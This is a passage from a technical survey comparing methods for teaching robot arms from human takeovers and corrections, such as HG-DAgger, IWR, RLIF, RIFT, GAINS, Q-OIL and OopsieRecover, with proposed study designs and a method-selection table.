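Other researchers could take a useful first step without human supervisors, since Chen and colleagues have released code for MEReQ and the methods they compared it with. They could rerun the simulated tasks with the snippets turned on for both MEReQ and MaxEnt-FT. They could then give the expert two or three disagreements with the prior policy, leave one of them off the feature list, and make the expert react late. Publishing the result of every seed would settle whether a single bad run produced the average on the erasing task.

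The human experiment should have two sessions on different days, with perhaps 20 to 30 supervisors at first. Before training, each supervisor would choose between recorded runs to show what they want, without the researchers assigning a preference or displaying a reward. They would then train the robot with two methods in random order. MEReQ and MaxEnt-FT would get the same features and snippets, and other supervisors would use HG-DAgger or IWR-FT. Training would last for the same number of supervised steps with every method and continue after the first success, so that a lucky round couldn't end the trial. The researchers would record the number of takeovers, the time spent steering and the time spent watching.

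Splitting training from testing removes the fixed order that limited the driving study. In the second session, each supervisor would watch four unlabelled policies in random order and could take over at any time: the original, the two they trained, and one trained by someone else. *When To Seek Help* (2024) randomized order in a simpler way, with a random half of its 20 participants starting with one robot policy and the rest starting with the other.

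Showing the supervisor the original policy again in the second session, along with the trained one, separates changes in the robot from changes in the person. Suppose a supervisor was in control 30% of the time with the original policy in the first session. In the second session, they are in control 18% of the time with the original policy and 8% with the trained one. The apparent improvement is 22 percentage points, but 12 of those come from the supervisor spending less time in control with the same policy, and the training accounts for the other 10.

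Comparing each person's own policy with one trained by somebody else tests whether the robot learned that person's particular preferences. If Ana is as happy with Ben's robot as with her own, training may have made the arm more competent without fitting it to her. The comparison only works if the supervisors want different things, which is another reason not to assign everyone the same preference.

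After each policy, supervisors would rate how the robot moved and, separately, how well they understood it. Some runs should use bottles and starting positions not seen in training, because a method that has inferred a preference should do better there than one that has memorised corrections. The analysis should compare methods within each person and use the person, not the run or the time step, as the unit of analysis. A small pilot would show how many people the full study needs, since three trials with one operator can't show how much supervisors differ.

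## When to infer a reward and when to learn from interventions directly

Many methods learn from takeovers without inferring a reward. In the bottle run described at the start, the person took over at steps 26 and 71 and steered for 20 steps in all. A method that copies corrections trains on those 20 actions, while one that learns to avoid takeovers may use only the two moments when the takeovers began. MEReQ infers a reward from the same 20 steps, but it needs a feature list, a simulator and a competent prior policy. The alternatives need less, but each has drawbacks.

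### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger is a variant of DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the states a robot visits with the actions they would have taken. DAgger can switch control between the expert and the robot at random, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people then feel a lag in the controls and steer worse. Their version lets the person decide when to take over and keep control until they hand it back. Only the steps under human control go into the training data $D_I$, along with some initial demonstrations, and the policy learns to reproduce them:

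$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_I}\,\|\pi(s) - a\|^2$$

In a driving task among parked cars, this learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or copying demonstrations alone.

Discarding the robot's own steps has a cost, as Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out. The retrained policy can change so much that it starts making a different set of mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the robot's steps $D_R$ as an anchor and draws equal numbers of training examples from the two sets:

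$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_I}\,\|\pi(s) - a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_R}\,\|\pi(s) - a\|^2$$

At an intervention rate of 20%, each human step counts four times as much as a robot step. Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR in simulation on two tasks: threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, and loading a coffee machine, with three operators. Every method in the table except the initial policy received about the same amount of new human data.

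| Training | Success at threading | Success with the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

When the researchers trained IWR on the data that HG-DAgger had collected, it still reached 87.3% and 85.6%. The gain therefore comes from how IWR uses the data, not from better data. (All these figures are for the best checkpoint of each training run, which flatters every method.)

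But the anchor is a problem when the robot's usual behaviour is what the person objects to. Suppose both sets contain the same state, in which the person's pushes average 0.1 in height and the robot's average 0.65. If the arm can push at any height, the loss is smallest at 0.375, so the arm gets only halfway to what the person wants. This may be part of why HG-DAgger mostly needed fewer expert samples than IWR in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the robots were competent and the interventions corrected their style.

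Sirius, the method that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, propose, tries to anchor the policy only to the robot's good steps. It gives each training example a weight according to its class $c$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,c)}\big[w(c)\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Sirius gives human corrections a high weight and the robot's steps just before a takeover a low one. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than earlier methods on two simulated tasks and 27% higher on two real ones. Sirius could also discard 85% of its stored data without losing performance, which matters for a robot that collects data every working day. However, it can treat bad actions from well before a takeover as good, as MEReQ can with its pseudo-expert samples.

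Copying also makes the robot's performance depend on how good its teacher is. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a cautious teacher who follows a slow car and a student who wants to overtake. If the teacher steps in whenever the student acts differently, the student never completes an overtake and can't learn that it works. Xue and colleagues prove that this rule limits how much better the student and teacher can drive together than the teacher drives alone. They instead have the teacher step in only when the student's action would lower the expected return by more than a set amount. The teachers in their experiments were trained policies, which can calculate this drop in return, while a person can only guess at it.

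### Learning a corrective action

*TRANSIC* (2024) avoids forgetting by leaving the original policy unchanged. This base policy comes from simulation, and a person watches it on the real robot and corrects it by remote control. A second policy, called the residual policy, learns from these corrections, and the robot then uses the two together. In the bottle task, the base policy might output a movement of 1 cm forward while the residual policy adds half a centimetre down.

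That addition is right when the tip is at 8 cm and wrong when it is at 2 cm, so the residual policy has to learn where each correction applies from examples. A height penalty covers both cases with one number. But a residual policy can correct something that nobody has described as a feature, such as a gripper that closes slightly late.

A residual policy can also be trained without takeovers. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one by reinforcement learning from a signal that shows only whether the task succeeded. The residual policy receives the base policy's proposed action and adds a correction whose size the designer can limit. The method was safe and efficient enough to train a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands entirely in the real world. It would not help the bottle arm's supervisor, however, because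 a high push that gets the bottle to the goal already counts as a success.

### Penalising what led to the takeover

Noticing a robot's mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data. In the bottle run, steps 25 and 70 get −1. The value function carries the penalty back to earlier steps, so the arm can also learn to avoid states that usually lead to takeovers.

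With RLIF, the person's corrections can be poor without limiting the final policy, and nobody has to list features. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variant, with a bigger advantage when the expert was worse. RLIF does need the timing of takeovers to track the quality of the robot's behaviour. In most of these tests, a simulated expert took over according to how much value the robot's action lost, which satisfies that requirement by design.

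### Why avoidance leaves many policies open

A robot can learn to avoid interventions without doing what its supervisor wants. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and when trained with RLIF, it learned to stay in the air.

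Their general argument describes a policy by its *occupancy*, $d(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor steps in there, the policy's expected rate of intervention is

$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The occupancies a robot can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and $I$ is linear. The occupancies with the fewest interventions therefore form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or a large flat region.

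With the three pushes, the policies form a triangle with a corner for each height. If the supervisor stops only pushes at height 1, every policy along the opposite edge avoids intervention, including one that always pushes at 0 and one that always pushes at 0.5. If the supervisor also stops pushes at 0.5, only the policy that always pushes at 0 avoids intervention. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest gap in the person's true reward between policies that avoid intervention equally well. With the fitted height weight of −3.45, the gap along the edge is 1.72. They also prove that whichever of these policies an algorithm picks, another would be better under some reward, so avoiding intervention isn't enough to determine which is best.

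Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), settles it with the prior policy $\pi_0$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the second term penalises drifting from the prior. In practice, RIFT runs residual Q-learning with a residual reward of −1 for each intervention. As $\omega$ shrinks toward zero, the robot first avoids interventions and then chooses among the remaining behaviour as the prior would. RLIF's entropy term treats all the remaining behaviour as equally good.

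The table shows what each approach would do in the limiting case where the supervisor stops only pushes at height 1 and the arm can also stand still. The last row uses the residual weight of −4.31, inferred from the ten pushes the person made themselves.

| | Stand still | Height 0 | Height 0.5 | Height 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 1.0% | 19.8% | 29.7% | 49.5% |
| Avoidance with entropy, as in RLIF | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
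| RIFT | 2.0% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Inferred residual reward | 4.0% | 79.5% | 13.8% | 2.7% |

RIFT keeps the arm working, whereas avoidance with entropy leaves it still a third of the time. But most of RIFT's pushes are at height 0.5, because the prior policy favored higher pushes and the supervisor never objected to that height. Inferring a reward gets closer to what the supervisor wants because it uses what they did after taking over, though it also allows a few pushes they would stop.

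In the lander experiments, Pronovost and colleagues also made the supervisor slow, forgetful or jumpy.

| Supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or mistakes | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the moments that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 98% of good runs by mistake | 43% | 78% |

These supervisors were all programs that could only stop the lander. In its original form, RLIF can also train on the steps a person takes after intervening, so it had less data in this comparison than it could normally use. RIFT also depends heavily on the prior policy. It barely changed a prior that had learned only from interventions and succeeded in nearly half its runs. When the supervisor watched only the lander's horizontal position, RIFT sometimes crashed the lander into the ground, which that supervisor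 would never have prevented.

A robot can avoid takeovers without fully satisfying its supervisor, as with the eraser that presses just hard enough to avoid them. An arm that only avoids takeovers can settle at 2.9 cm, just inside the simulated supervisor's height limit, although lowering the tip to 2 cm would increase the supervisor's reward by 0.072 per step. A learner that has inferred a height penalty will keep lowering the tip. If that penalty is wrong, though, the extra lowering serves no purpose, while an avoidance method would leave the arm at a height that doesn't trigger a takeover.

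### Combining takeovers with a task reward

If the robot can detect when it has finished the task, a person's takeovers can help it practise. HIL-SERL, as Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it, adds the person's corrections to the stored experience the robot uses for reinforcement learning. The corrections show the robot useful actions early on, and the task reward then determines which actions it keeps, so the final policy can be better than the person's steering.

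HIL-SERL doesn't explicitly use the timing of interventions. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does, and it allows for how erratic that timing is. The researchers showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

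GAINS rewards success with +10 and gives −1 to the step before a takeover. It estimates the whole spread of an action's possible returns, not only the average, because the same action may or may not provoke a takeover. It then prefers actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. Suppose one action always returns 4, while another returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 4.5. But if GAINS averages only the lowest 70% of outcomes, the second action scores about 2.1, so GAINS picks the first.

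On a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS reached 94% success, and Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, its success rate passed 90% within an hour. In simulation, people chose when to step in, but trained policies supplied the corrections. For the two hardest tasks, including box arranging, the researchers had trained those policies with GAINS, so the corrections may have suited GAINS better than the other methods. On the two easier tasks, another method that partly imitates corrections did about as well as GAINS and learned faster.

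Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL after finding that people's corrections were often poor. It uses takeovers as hints about where to explore, adding a bonus $b$ to the reward of every step under human control. With a single value function, the robot would learn to get into situations that prompt a takeover. If $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonuses from a 12-step takeover could add about 1.1 to the value of the state where it began, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task.

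Q-OIL therefore learns two value functions. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic $Q_{\text{opt}}$ adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r_{\text{task}} + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{person in control}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big]$$

The bonus can't propagate back to the steps that led to the takeover. The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}}$ plus a small term for imitating corrections. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus appears in less of the data and loses influence.

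Teegavarapu and colleagues used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two robot arms. The best alternative, BC+RL, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but had no bonus.

| Task | Test runs | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% |
| Pick up a test tube and pour coffee beans from it | 10 | 30% | 70% |

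The two methods differed greatly on the backpack task. On the coffee task, the result was seven successes against three, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. Both methods learned the first half of each task, and Q-OIL did better at the harder steps in the second half, such as stretching the pocket open.

None of this helps much with a preference that the task reward omits. In the bottle task, Q-OIL's bonus would encourage low pushes while the supervisor was still correcting high ones. Once the corrections stopped, the learner would go back to a reward under which a high push is just as good as a low one. GAINS would keep a penalty for provoking takeovers, but as with RLIF, it would be unclear what the person wanted instead.

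### Correcting vision-language-action models

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes ways to adapt them to a particular robot or task, from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning during deployment. According to *PACER* (2026), two systems combine takeovers with the robot's own runs by *advantage conditioning*: π\*0.6, a VLA that Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, and the later SOP. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. The model learns from good and bad actions together, with a signal that tells them apart, and the robot then runs the model with the signal set to good.

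Other methods turn takeovers into different training signals. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes APO, which treats interventions as preferences between actions, and Hi-ORS, which discards runs with a negative reward and keeps the successful corrected ones. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct the VLA's proposed action, and how consistent the correction would be in each direction of movement. If people always lower the tip but vary in how they move it sideways, the policy must stay close to the height people choose but can vary sideways. This comes closer to inferring what people care about, but it constrains movements and doesn't assign values to outcomes.

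One practical reason to avoid MEReQ here is that it needs the probability of each action under the prior policy. *PACER* notes that VLAs that generate movements by flow matching, a relative of diffusion, don't directly provide usable probabilities. RIFT has the same difficulty.

Among these VLA methods, only OopsieRecover infers an explicit objective from takeovers, and it needs the person to explain each one in words. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, published it in November 2026. Suppose a robot knocks a mug against a coffee machine, and the person takes over and says to keep the mug clear of it. The method then works as follows:

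1. A vision-language model picks out the relevant objects, and a tracker follows their positions in three dimensions before and during the takeover.
2. The vision-language model writes a short program with a gate, which switches the correction on near the machine, and a cost, which grows as the mug gets too close.
3. The learner checks that the average cost was higher before the takeover than during it, and higher than after the robot resumed. If not, the vision-language model revises the program.
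4. When the cost passes a threshold in a later run, the VLA proposes several movements. The robot predicts where each would take the objects and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

The VLA itself never changes, so it can't lose any skills it already has. Every candidate movement comes from the VLA, apart from a few simple ones that the designer can add, so the robot also stays close to its usual behaviour without having to calculate probabilities.

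In a simulated coffee-mug task, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger reached 28%. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many. On a real arm, three to six corrections per task raised the average share of each task completed from 35.1% to 61.0%. In another test, the researchers learned a cost function from a single correction, then steered the robot toward the same collision in ten new scenes, and the robot avoided it in all ten.

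These results are good evidence that an explicit objective learned from very little data can carry over to new scenes. They are weaker evidence for inferring the objective from takeovers alone, because HG-DAgger didn't get the spoken explanations that the learner got. The learner also sets its threshold at the lowest cost seen just before a takeover, so it may interfere when nothing is wrong. Unlike maximum-entropy inference, it has no model of human error and doesn't estimate how much the person would give up to satisfy the preference. Most of the corrections fixed failures such as collisions and missed grasps, which people tend to agree about.

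### Choosing a method

The bottle arm is close to an ideal case for MEReQ because the designer can guess that height matters, the prior policy pushes well, and the physics is easy to simulate. But when a person taught that task, HG-DAgger needed nearly as few corrections as MEReQ, and it is far simpler to build. HG-DAgger is worth trying first unless the robot has to apply the preference in new situations. For a robot that folds laundry with a VLA, it may be impossible to list the relevant features or simulate the cloth, so copying the person's corrections or using spoken ones is more realistic.

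The answers in the table can conflict. MEReQ can't be used without both a simulator and a feature list, however useful an explicit reward would be. The other rows are matters of degree.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the designer list the features that the person may care about? | Infer a reward over a short list of them. | Copy corrections with IWR or Sirius, or ask for spoken explanations as OopsieRecover does. |
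| Is the prior policy already good at the task? | Infer only the difference with MEReQ, or use RIFT if the supervisor can only stop the robot. | Collect full demonstrations, or use reinforcement learning with corrections. |
| Is there a simulator that predicts the robot's behaviour well? | MEReQ can practise between sessions without the person. | Copy corrections, or practise on the real robot if that is safe. |
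| Does a task reward cover what the person wants? | Use HIL-SERL, GAINS or Q-OIL. | Infer the missing part, or copy corrections. |
| Are the person's corrections good enough to imitate? | HG-DAgger is the simplest choice, and IWR or Sirius forgets less. | Use takeovers as hints or penalties, as in Q-OIL or RIFT. Infer a reward only if the errors are mostly random. |
| Will people need to inspect the preference or reuse it on another task or robot? | Infer an explicit reward or cost, and test it under the new conditions. | A method that changes only the policy is enough. |
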